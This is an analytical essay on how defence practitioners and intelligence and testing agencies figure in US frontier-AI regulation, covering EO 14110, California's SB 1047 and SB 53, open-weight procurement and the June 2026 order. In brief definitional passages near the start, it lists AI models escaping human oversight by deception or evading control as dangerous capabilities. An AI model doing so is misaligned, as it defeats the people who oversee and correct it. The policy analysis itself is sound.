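# Defence and national security officials in the debate over regulating frontier AI

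## The people, the rules and the question

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments and legislatures in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have drafted rules specifically for these models, and some are now law. Much of the argument over these rules concerns national security. Supporters of a rule warn that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen or help a hostile state shut down a power grid. Opponents warn that the rule would slow domestic developers and give China an advantage. Both sides use a national security framing, meaning they argue for or against a rule mainly by its effect on military strength, weapons risk, espionage or rivalry with other states.

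Armed forces also buy AI built on commercial models, so civil rules on those models affect them as customers. People who plan operations, run procurement programmes or maintain aircraft learn things that legislators and AI researchers have little reason to know. It is less clear how much they take part in the debate over frontier AI, or whether they should.

### What counts as a frontier model

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. Examples of dangerous capabilities included letting a non-expert design a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. The word "could"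 matters because many of the precautions they proposed would apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. They conceded that the definition was too loose for a regulator to apply.

Laws therefore fall back on things that someone can count or test: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or the model's results on set tasks. Laws used computing power first, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) over the whole of training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of that threshold.

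Belfield grants that regulating by capability would be more direct, but governments often learn of a capability only once the model exists or the public is using it, and by then someone may have stolen the model. A count of operations is available in advance, and a threshold based on it spares small firms, which cannot afford training runs of that size. Belfield himself says, however, that the method depends on capability continuing to rise with computing power, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model. The threshold is therefore a proxy that will need revising as the technology changes.

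### The kinds of rule

Reporting requirements are the lightest form of regulation. They let a regulator see what is going on but don't give it the power to stop it. Belfield sorts the reporting duties that governments had begun to place on developers by 2024 into four kinds: notify the government before a frontier training run, describe the security around it, report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests.

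A more demanding rule is testing before release, in which the developer or a government laboratory checks the model for dangerous capabilities. They often do this by red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Proposals differ on who runs the tests and on what happens if a model does badly.

In an audit, an outside party checks that the developer did what it promised. Belfield would extend audits to data centres. In one scheme he describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

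Under licensing, a developer would need the government's permission to release a model, or even to start training it. Belfield compares this to the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He expects licensing to arrive gradually, if at all, with notification leading first to a required risk assessment and eventually to a permit. Anderljung and colleagues list licensing as one option and warn that it could harm innovation if a government gets the balance wrong.

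Limits on publishing weights are somewhat different, because they concern how a model is released. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so others can run and modify the model themselves, and the developer cannot recall it. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024), Masao Dahlgren, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed the proposals of the time, which included export controls, licensing rules and liability regimes. Supporters feared that malicious users would modify open models to find software vulnerabilities or get instructions for making weapons, and that rival states would learn from the models. Opponents argued that publication speeds up research, lets outsiders find and repair flaws, and keeps a few companies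 from controlling the technology. Dahlgren judged the evidence on relative risk incomplete, as did the US Department of Commerce in its assessment that year.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its text (Federal Register, 2023) shows how far defence vocabulary had already entered the debate over AI. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", a phrase that echoes export control, where dual-use goods have both civil and military applications. It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks;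 and escaping human oversight by deception.

The legal basis also came from defence. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to direct private industry for national defence, and CSIS described its use to regulate the commercial AI market as unprecedented. The Secretary of Commerce was to use it to make developers report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and their red-teaming results. Until Commerce settled on permanent criteria, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

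So Commerce, a civilian department, used a power that came from a defence statute. It had to consult the Secretary of Defense on the criteria, along with the Secretaries of State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

In 2024 the Commerce Department tried to turn the reporting duty into a standing regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding AI developers to the bureau's rules on surveys of the defence industrial base, the firms and suppliers on which a country's armed forces depend. The bureau, which routinely conducts such surveys, argued when it announced the plan that models able to withstand cyberattack and hard for adversaries to misuse were "imperative for maintaining national defense". President Trump rescinded the underlying order on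 January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### California's SB 1047

The second case came from a state legislature, which has no responsibility for defence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

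The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026, and would have had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Fines for the most serious violations could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

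A new Board of Frontier Models was to have nine members, including one expert in weapons of mass destruction and one in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the legislature reserved no seat for anyone with experience of military operations or procurement. A developer's safety duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. A company supplying the Pentagon could have relied on that exemption for the contracted work, but not for selling the same model to the public.

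Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it in security terms. When Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that it dealt with hypothetical dangers, Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that its subject was "severe and very tangible risks to national security and public safety". He quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, on the danger of leaving such technology wholly in private hands. He also presented the bill as milder than licensing, which he noted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended. When the bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, opened with cyberattacks and weapons.

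The bill's opponents also cited national security. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle weapons risks, and listed the White House science office, the Department of Commerce, the National Security Council and "the various defense and intelligence agencies" as the bodies it thought competent. The company argued that states would weaken everyone's defences if they competed for the few people with the right expertise. According to Payment Expert (2024), Wiener replied that the bill had the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence.

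Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, because he objected to its threshold. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. Jurisdiction was not his reason, and he expressly disagreed with those who thought California had no part in regulating the technology's national security implications.

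Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 by the same author, a year to the day after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All developers of frontier models must publish a report before deploying one, and normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and duties before training.

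### Who "national security officials" are

In these disputes "national security experts" and "defence agencies" appear as if they were one body with one opinion. They cover at least five kinds of people, who know different things:

- Political leaders, including the appointees who head departments, know what the government wants and what it will give up to get it.
- Intelligence agencies know what foreign states and criminal groups are attempting, and how they go about it.
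- Technical testers know what a model can do under trial, and how far to trust the measurement.
- Military operators know whether a system works in the field, with poor communications, little time and an enemy trying to break it.
- Acquisition professionals know what suppliers charge, what rights a contract secures, and what happens when the only vendor raises its price or walks away.

The last and least familiar group includes programme managers, contracting officers, cost analysts, the testers who check that a purchase performs as promised, and the officials who manage sustainment. Sustainment means keeping a system working after purchase by repairing and updating it and, for AI, also retuning it as conditions change. More broadly, a defence practitioner is someone whose job is to plan, run, test, supply or maintain military forces and systems. This definition excludes political appointees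 and outside analysts, however well informed.

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has three offices that matter most in this debate. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) coordinates the department's use of AI. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees science and new technology, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees buying and upkeep. Both under secretaries are political appointees, but career officials and military officers do most of the work under them.

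The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the department, handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", a category based on cyber capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian body in the Department of Commerce that tests AI models. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which both Newsom and OpenAI cited in 2024.

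### The question

Dahlgren, who worked on missile defence at CSIS, approached AI regulation from the customer's point of view. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, helped pay for his brief, which drew on two private roundtables whose participants included Defense Department experts. He wrote that arguments over regulating models use the language of national security but "should involve a broader swath of national security practitioners, including defense acquisition professionals". He recommended that parts of the department, including the CDAO, independently assess the country's capacity to develop AI-powered systems and how open models affect that capacity.

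He was thinking of open-weight models, and SB 1047 was still before the legislature when he held his roundtables. But the point applies to frontier rules in general, and it raises three questions. Are defence practitioners missing from the debate? What would it take to include them, given that serving officials cannot simply join a public campaign for or against a bill? And what could an assessment of capacity add to the existing debate?

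Two terms in that last question need defining. National AI development capacity is a country's ability to build, adapt and maintain capable AI systems, given its chips, power, data, skilled people, capital and competing suppliers. "Independent" can mean that a government reaches a judgement without relying on industry's claims, or that a body outside both government and industry makes the judgement. Dahlgren's recommendation to the department is independent only in the first sense.

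The answers fall into three positions. Dahlgren argues that practitioners and buyers belong in the debate because rules on commercial models shape what the armed forces can later buy and maintain. Others would let intelligence and testing agencies lead, because judging how dangerous a model is takes secret knowledge of threats and skill in measurement, which a procurement office seldom has. A third group would keep defence at a distance from civil rules, arguing that a department that buys AI has its own interest in how the state regulates the sellers.

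## The case for including defence practitioners and buyers

Dahlgren writes in the CSIS brief that the armed forces might use generative AI to sort raw intelligence, handle the Pentagon's paperwork, or let aircraft, trucks and ships navigate themselves. Much of the research behind the technology happens in companies and universities. If the forces adopt it widely, he reasons, the companies that train foundation models will become a critical part of the defence industrial base, which would make training a model a kind of defence production.

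If that is right, a civil rule that drives out smaller developers leaves the Pentagon with only a few suppliers to choose from. Dahlgren complained that nobody had counted this effect. The department's own AI strategies dealt with how to adopt the technology and paid little attention to what the industry would look like by the time the department adopted it. He wants acquisition professionals in the debate because they deal with the consequences when a market shrinks.

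The prediction has held up fairly well. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, in its first five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. But dependence on commercial models is still partly a choice, and some critics think it's a bad one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) objects to the military repurposing of commercial models trained on private as well as public data, which it describes as a covert spread of surveillance and targeting technology. If these critics persuaded the department to keep its systems separate from commercial models, civil rules would matter much less to it.

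### The warning from ships and aircraft

Dahlgren bases his warning on two older industries, shipbuilding and aerospace. He blames civil policy for a shipbuilding base that China, by his figure, outproduces 230 to 1. He also says consolidation is sped up by the Jones Act, the 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between US ports to be built, owned and crewed by Americans. His aerospace example is the "Last Supper" of 1993, a dinner at which Pentagon leaders told defence executives that shrinking budgets could not support all their companies. Many mergers followed. He writes that defence acquisition lost much of its speed and capacity as such industries consolidated.

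Both examples support the claim that a decision about market structure can hurt a military customer for decades, but they don't show that the decision comes out better when defence has a say in it. The Pentagon itself delivered the message in 1993, so defence officials were involved when the aerospace industry consolidated. The Jones Act is part of a statute that lists national defence as one of its purposes.

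### Four claims for open-weight models

Dahlgren thinks that open-weight models could help the department in four ways.

One way open weights can help buyers is by adding suppliers. Training a leading model takes enormous datasets, scarce chips and expensive staff, and running it uses a lot of energy. Few firms can afford this, so he expects the industry to consolidate. With open weights, a smaller firm can start from a model that someone else has paid to train and compete on what it builds on top. The gap in quality between open and closed models looked small at the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Meta reported 87.3 percent for its largest open Llama 3.1 model, and OpenAI reported 88.7 percent for its closed GPT-4o.

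But Dahlgren admits that many of the competitive open models came from well-resourced developers. The Pentagon might have dozens of firms that can adapt a model but still depend on a handful that can make one, any of which could stop releasing its models openly. Withers (2024) warned that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the wait for open models comparable to the leading ones, in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

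Dahlgren puts more weight on sustainment. Retuning a military model may require government data, and the performance of closed models has drifted over time. If only the original developer holds the weights, only that developer can retune the model or inspect its internals for faults. With published weights, the department could ask several contractors to bid for the work. Even if it bought a closed model, an open alternative might help it get better terms.

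The third claim is about security. The department can run an open model on its own computers, without certifying an outside developer or sending data to one, and contractors can add classified information to it there. Local models could also help on the battlefield, because a unit facing an enemy with advanced electronic warfare may be unable to radio the mainland, or even its own advanced post, as Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) reported. Dahlgren also counts outside scrutiny of the weights as a security benefit, but somebody has to do that work. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, says companies that use open-source software should help maintain it, and applies the same principle to open models.

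Finally, the armed forces have specialised needs that a company with millions of civilian customers may never meet. Dahlgren's example is searching documents by meaning, a task on which open models led the performance tables. McSpadden (2026), a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel and intelligence officer, gives military examples, such as drafting the next day's air tasking order, getting an aircraft repaired sooner, or spotting a supply shortage. He wants Air Force software teams to build such tools themselves instead of waiting for a vendor to do it. He accepts that some work on intelligence sources, advanced weapons and strategic planning will need closed models, and Dahlgren also sees a place for both kinds.

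### The helicopter contract

Dahlgren uses the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, the US Army's planned successor to the Black Hawk helicopter, to show how much a military buyer will pay to avoid dependence. By his account, the Army chose a vendor that gave it full access to the technical data needed for maintenance, and rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower because that bid did not fully meet the open-architecture requirements.

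Sikorsky, which had teamed with Boeing, lost and protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also rules on disputes over federal contracts. According to the ruling, GAO's *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation* (2023), the Army put Bell's winning bid at $8.087 billion and Sikorsky's at $4.445 billion. The Army had told both firms that engineering design and product support each counted for more than price, and that a single "unacceptable" rating on any non-price factor would rule a bid out.

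The Army also required a modular open systems approach, as Congress does for such programmes. This means designing a weapon so that the military and its suppliers can replace or upgrade one part without much disturbing the rest. To show that its design would work this way, each bidder had to list the aircraft's functions and assign each to a part of it. Sikorsky's first proposal assigned some functions to subsystems but not others. The Army's comments mentioned subsystems at least 20 times. In its final proposal, Sikorsky removed the subsystem assignments and promised to make them later. The Army compared the result to a picture of a house from the outside, which doesn't show where the kitchen is. It rated the architecture unacceptable, and GAO upheld the decision.

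Dahlgren's version omits that the Army scored data rights separately, by deducting a credit from each bidder's price. Sikorsky earned a credit of $361 million and Bell $292 million, so the Army rated the losing bid better on data. The $3.6 billion also does not measure what the Army would pay for openness, because an unacceptable bid could not win at any price and officials said they could not fully assess whether Sikorsky's price was realistic.

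The Army insisted on a design with replaceable parts. The closest equivalent in AI software is probably a system that lets its owner replace one model with another. This requires a common interface and some testing, and closed models can meet the requirement as well as open ones.

Equipment already in service is a better example of Dahlgren's point about maintenance than the helicopter. Data rights determine how the Pentagon may use and share a contractor's technical information. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) compares doing without that information to attempting a major car repair with no manual. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that none of the five programmes in the review fully met the department's policy on planning for these rights. For the F-35 fighter, the services depend on contractors who set the cost and timing of approved repairs. According to The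 Maritime Executive, the Pentagon still did not own an illustrated parts breakdown of the aircraft in March 2025.

### How far model weights resemble maintenance data

Model weights are comparable to repair data up to a point. A department without the weights has to go back to the developer when a model needs deep changes, just as an air force without repair data has to go back to the manufacturer. In both cases the supplier knows that the customer has no alternative.

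Unlike a repair manual, a model's weights are the model itself, in the form of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of how it works. A contractor who has the weights can test and retune the model but may still be unable to say why it fails. To work that out, the contractor would also want the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models do not release.

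Maintenance data also normally goes to one customer, under terms that limit who else may see it, whereas an open-weight developer gives the weights to everybody. The department could in principle ask for similarly restricted terms, buying the right to hold a closed model's weights and let cleared contractors work on them. Dahlgren doubts that closed developers would agree, and he may be right, but that is a matter of bargaining power and doesn't show that competitive maintenance requires publishing the weights.

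The Army will fly its new helicopter for decades and cannot switch to a competitor's when the repair bills rise. But AI models become outdated within months, and a customer unhappy with one can often replace it. The case for owning a model's weights is strongest where replacement is hard, for instance when engineers have built the model into a weapon and certified the two together.

### What the brief rests on, and what suppliers want

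Dahlgren subtitled the brief "A Preliminary Assessment". He held the two private roundtables on July 10 and August 1, 2024, with people from the Departments of Defense and Energy, AI and defence firms, investors, universities and nonprofits, and he also interviewed experts in government and industry. The Omidyar Network helped fund the work, as did general support for CSIS's Missile Defense Project. Dahlgren published no record of who said what. He doesn't estimate how much the Defense Department would save by using open models or lose if a law restricted them, but he concludes that someone should now do so.

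Dahlgren wrote that an open ecosystem "could" benefit the department. A later article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, was less careful with his findings. It repeated his list of benefits but wrote that research suggested an open ecosystem "would" benefit the department.

The same summer, the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body with more than 1,700 corporate members, answered a Pentagon request for comments on adopting AI. NDIA (2024) agreed that defence firms would come to depend on commercial AI because they could not pay for the best developers. It was less hopeful than Dahlgren about open models, complaining that every major commercial one had a licence that ruled out defence applications. It asked the Pentagon to negotiate this restriction away, and added that a model's integrity was harder to check when its weights were released without the training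 data and code. NDIA said that relying on commercial models, or on open ones with limited licences, created "risk and dependencies", so the Pentagon should consider whether to build its own frontier models and share them with contractors.

The association wanted voluntary rules tied to specific uses. It warned that a single approach for all AI could slow the department's access to useful technology. It also asked the federal government to consider whether to override the growing number of differing state laws.

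Much of this supports bringing defence into the debate, but the association speaks for sellers, who disagree with buyers on one central point. Dahlgren wants the department to obtain enough access to a model for rival contractors to maintain it. The association objected to the department's "take-all" approach to intellectual property and urged it to accept commercial terms, arguing that start-ups would otherwise decline to work with it. A legislator who heard only from defence contractors would learn little about the problems of being locked in to one of them. The association also thought buyers needed training to recognise AI, set criteria for evaluating it and write suitable contract terms, so some acquisition professionals may not yet have the knowledge that Dahlgren hopes they will bring.

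### What the armed forces use

Most publicly known military AI runs on closed models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Open-weight models appear mainly in agreements and plans. Two companies that work on open models, Nvidia (with its Nemotron family) and the start-up Reflection AI, were among those that agreed in May 2026 to supply classified networks. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from any developer. Brigadier General Reid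 Novotny, its chief AI officer, said this was "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He was describing an option, and said operators already had what they needed.

The most detailed technical evidence comes from a vendor, EdgeRunner AI, which took OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and trained it further on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. The resulting model is small enough to run on a laptop with no network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares it with GPT-5, then one of the best closed models, using four sets of military questions on infantry and other combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. With each set run at three levels of reasoning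 effort, EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

The company calls this parity, which is too generous. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly on small tests. The cyber set had 142 questions, and at medium effort the small model's error rate there was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, but the margin of uncertainty was too wide to tell whether the difference was real. At high effort, the small model was clearly worse on battlefield medicine. EdgeRunner also wrote the tests and hasn't published them, citing national security, though it invites US military members and civil servants to request an audit. The experiment doesn't show that any unit uses the product, but it does make Dahlgren's fourth claim more credible than it was in 2024.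 It also suggests that the licensing problem has eased, since a defence firm could build openly on an American company's model.

Dahlgren asked the department to record where its systems use open models and how many newer suppliers rely on them. Two years later there seems to be no public count, so outsiders cannot tell how common open models are in fielded systems.

### Objections and replies

If a developer publishes a model's weights for the Pentagon's benefit, everyone else gets them too. Reuters reported on November 1, 2024 that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open weights. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open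 Source AI Race* (2024) describes the episode and draws the opposite conclusion. EdgeRunner's method would presumably also work for a foreign army with its own manuals.

Dahlgren had three replies to such worries. Criminals and hostile states also misuse closed models. In recent exercises on biological weapons, teams with a language model had performed about as well as teams without one. And if American open models disappeared, Chinese ones might replace them.

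The reply about weapons exercises is less convincing now because it described the models of 2024. By April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking abilities, and only some government agencies had access, as Axios reported. A developer can restrict access to a closed model in this way, but not to a model whose weights it has published. The reply about Chinese models seems stronger now, since Chinese firms have promoted their open models heavily abroad and an American general is planning for the possibility that his own operators will ask for one.

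Another objection is that closed developers have been more accommodating than Dahlgren expected. He foresaw a slow process in which the department might have to certify the application vendor and the model developer separately. Newer AI companies now say that getting onto secret and top-secret networks takes less than three months, down from 18 or more, according to Republic World. After the department fell out with Anthropic over contract terms, it replaced one closed supplier with others. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. He shares Dahlgren's worry about single vendors, but his remedy is to buy from several.

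Supporters of open weights can answer that this works only while several firms compete and accept the department's terms. A company that changes its mind cannot take back weights it has published, and a unit cut off from the network needs a model on its own hardware regardless of the contracts. These are good arguments for weapons and field equipment, but they matter less for office work. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil gave no programming access and no way to build agents. Published weights alone would not remove that obstacle, since it comes from how the department runs its own platform.

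Even if all four of Dahlgren's claims are true, a rule restricting open weights could still be worth having. It might make military software more expensive to maintain but prevent an attack serious enough to justify the expense. Dahlgren doesn't deny this. He wants governments to include the cost to defence when they weigh the risks and benefits.

The harm to defence users depends heavily on how the rule is drawn, and for some rules it may be small. SB 1047 and the 2023 executive order both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 20 billion parameters, the size that EdgeRunner adapted, would need more than 800 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers have reported using. A rule with that threshold would not apply to the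 laptop model, but it could still affect it indirectly, because developers often use a large model to help train small ones. The rule would apply directly to any open model big enough to rival the best closed ones. Programme managers are well placed to say which of these models their systems need, and what they would do without them.

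## The case for leaving the lead to intelligence and testing agencies

A programme manager who knows which models an aircraft's software depends on may still not know whether the newest one can break into a power company's network. On this view, testers and intelligence officers can find that out, so they should lead on frontier rules, and military buyers and operators should adapt to those rules as other customers do.

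There are good reasons to leave the lead to intelligence and testing agencies. If testing shows that a model can take down a power grid, that finding holds regardless of how useful the model would be to a military repair depot. Defence buyers can say what a rule will cost, but legislators can't do much with that information until they know how large the danger is. Much of the evidence is secret, and procurement officials' security clearances don't automatically give them access to it. New models also come out quickly, so a committee that heard from every military service before each release would either delay the release or reach its conclusion after the public already had the model.

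### Why companies cannot do it alone

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers that CNAS published in November 2025, gives the fullest support for putting government security experts in charge. It calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The report argues that companies understand their models better than anyone in government does, but lack the expertise to judge what a new capability means for national security and have too little commercial reason to manage the danger.

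Supporters of this approach cite nuclear weapons as an area where AI companies lack the necessary expertise. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's warheads, to assess whether its models create nuclear risks. A company could hardly do this alone, because it would need to know which facts about a weapon matter, and the government keeps many of those secret.

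Supporters of this approach cite Google in their argument about incentives. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it took three weeks to publish a brief description of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who complained. One late report doesn't prove much about an industry, but the reasoning is sound. A developer bears the loss from delaying a release, but if a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital.

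The report also gives a reason to trust measurement over professional judgement. Most virologists in one survey predicted that no AI model would outperform a top team in their field until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Officers and engineers who know a tool well might misjudge the next version just as badly.

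Egan and colleagues want CAISI to become the government's lead agency on AI risk. They also want CAISI and the White House science office to draw up plans for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. They base part of their case for clear federal leadership on the history of aviation. Several agencies and the military shared oversight of early commercial flying, which led to bureaucratic conflict and weak enforcement until Congress created a single regulator in 1958. Egan and colleagues admit the comparison is imperfect, since aircraft fail in more obvious ways than AI does.

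All this supports giving security experts in government a lead over the companies, but it doesn't follow that military buyers should stay out. The report argues for federal involvement partly because the government needs to see new capabilities early so it can use them in national defence. Operators and acquisition professionals would do much of that work.

### What the June 2026 order says

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, divides the work largely in line with this view. It gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to design a test and a framework for using it, with Defense acting through the director of the NSA and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Institute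 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The officials also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order assigns that determination to the director of NSA, who must first consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and "other representatives of the Department of War, as appropriate".

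"Such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, so that one official sets the threshold and then decides which models meet it.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The 30 days come before release to this select group, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, although press accounts often described a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the group may have exclusive access to the model.

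The order also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a licence, but the clause does not prevent them from restricting a model under another law, as the administration did ten days later.

The text names neither the CDAO nor the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The NSA director could invite either as one of the "other representatives", but he doesn't have to. One clause does deal with customers, directing the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Defense Department, by contrast, is directed to defend its own networks.

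Companies had more influence on the text. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. President Trump cancelled the signing of that draft in May, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to "a few last-minute calls". Limiting the number of formal participants evidently did not keep other interests out, and the delay in May was not caused by consulting too many military officers.

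### How far the government had carried it out

The officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13. It seems not to have been released by early December either.

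Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the NSA has tested or whether it has designated any.

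More is known about two cases from before the framework existed. On June 12 the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts both cases and concludes that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is on the left and openly distrusts the president, still allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion about the programme.

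A company that watched these cases would think hard before declining a voluntary review. The cases don't show how the NSA's tests work, though, because the framework was not yet finished.

On December 3 the White House said that six companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. These deadlines come from an accord that the companies signed in September, which is separate from the June order, so they don't show progress on that order.

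### CAISI's part

The other institution this view depends on is CAISI. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, and CAISI has no power to stop a release. It evaluates what a model can do and how well the developer's safeguards hold up, and it has a role in the June framework.

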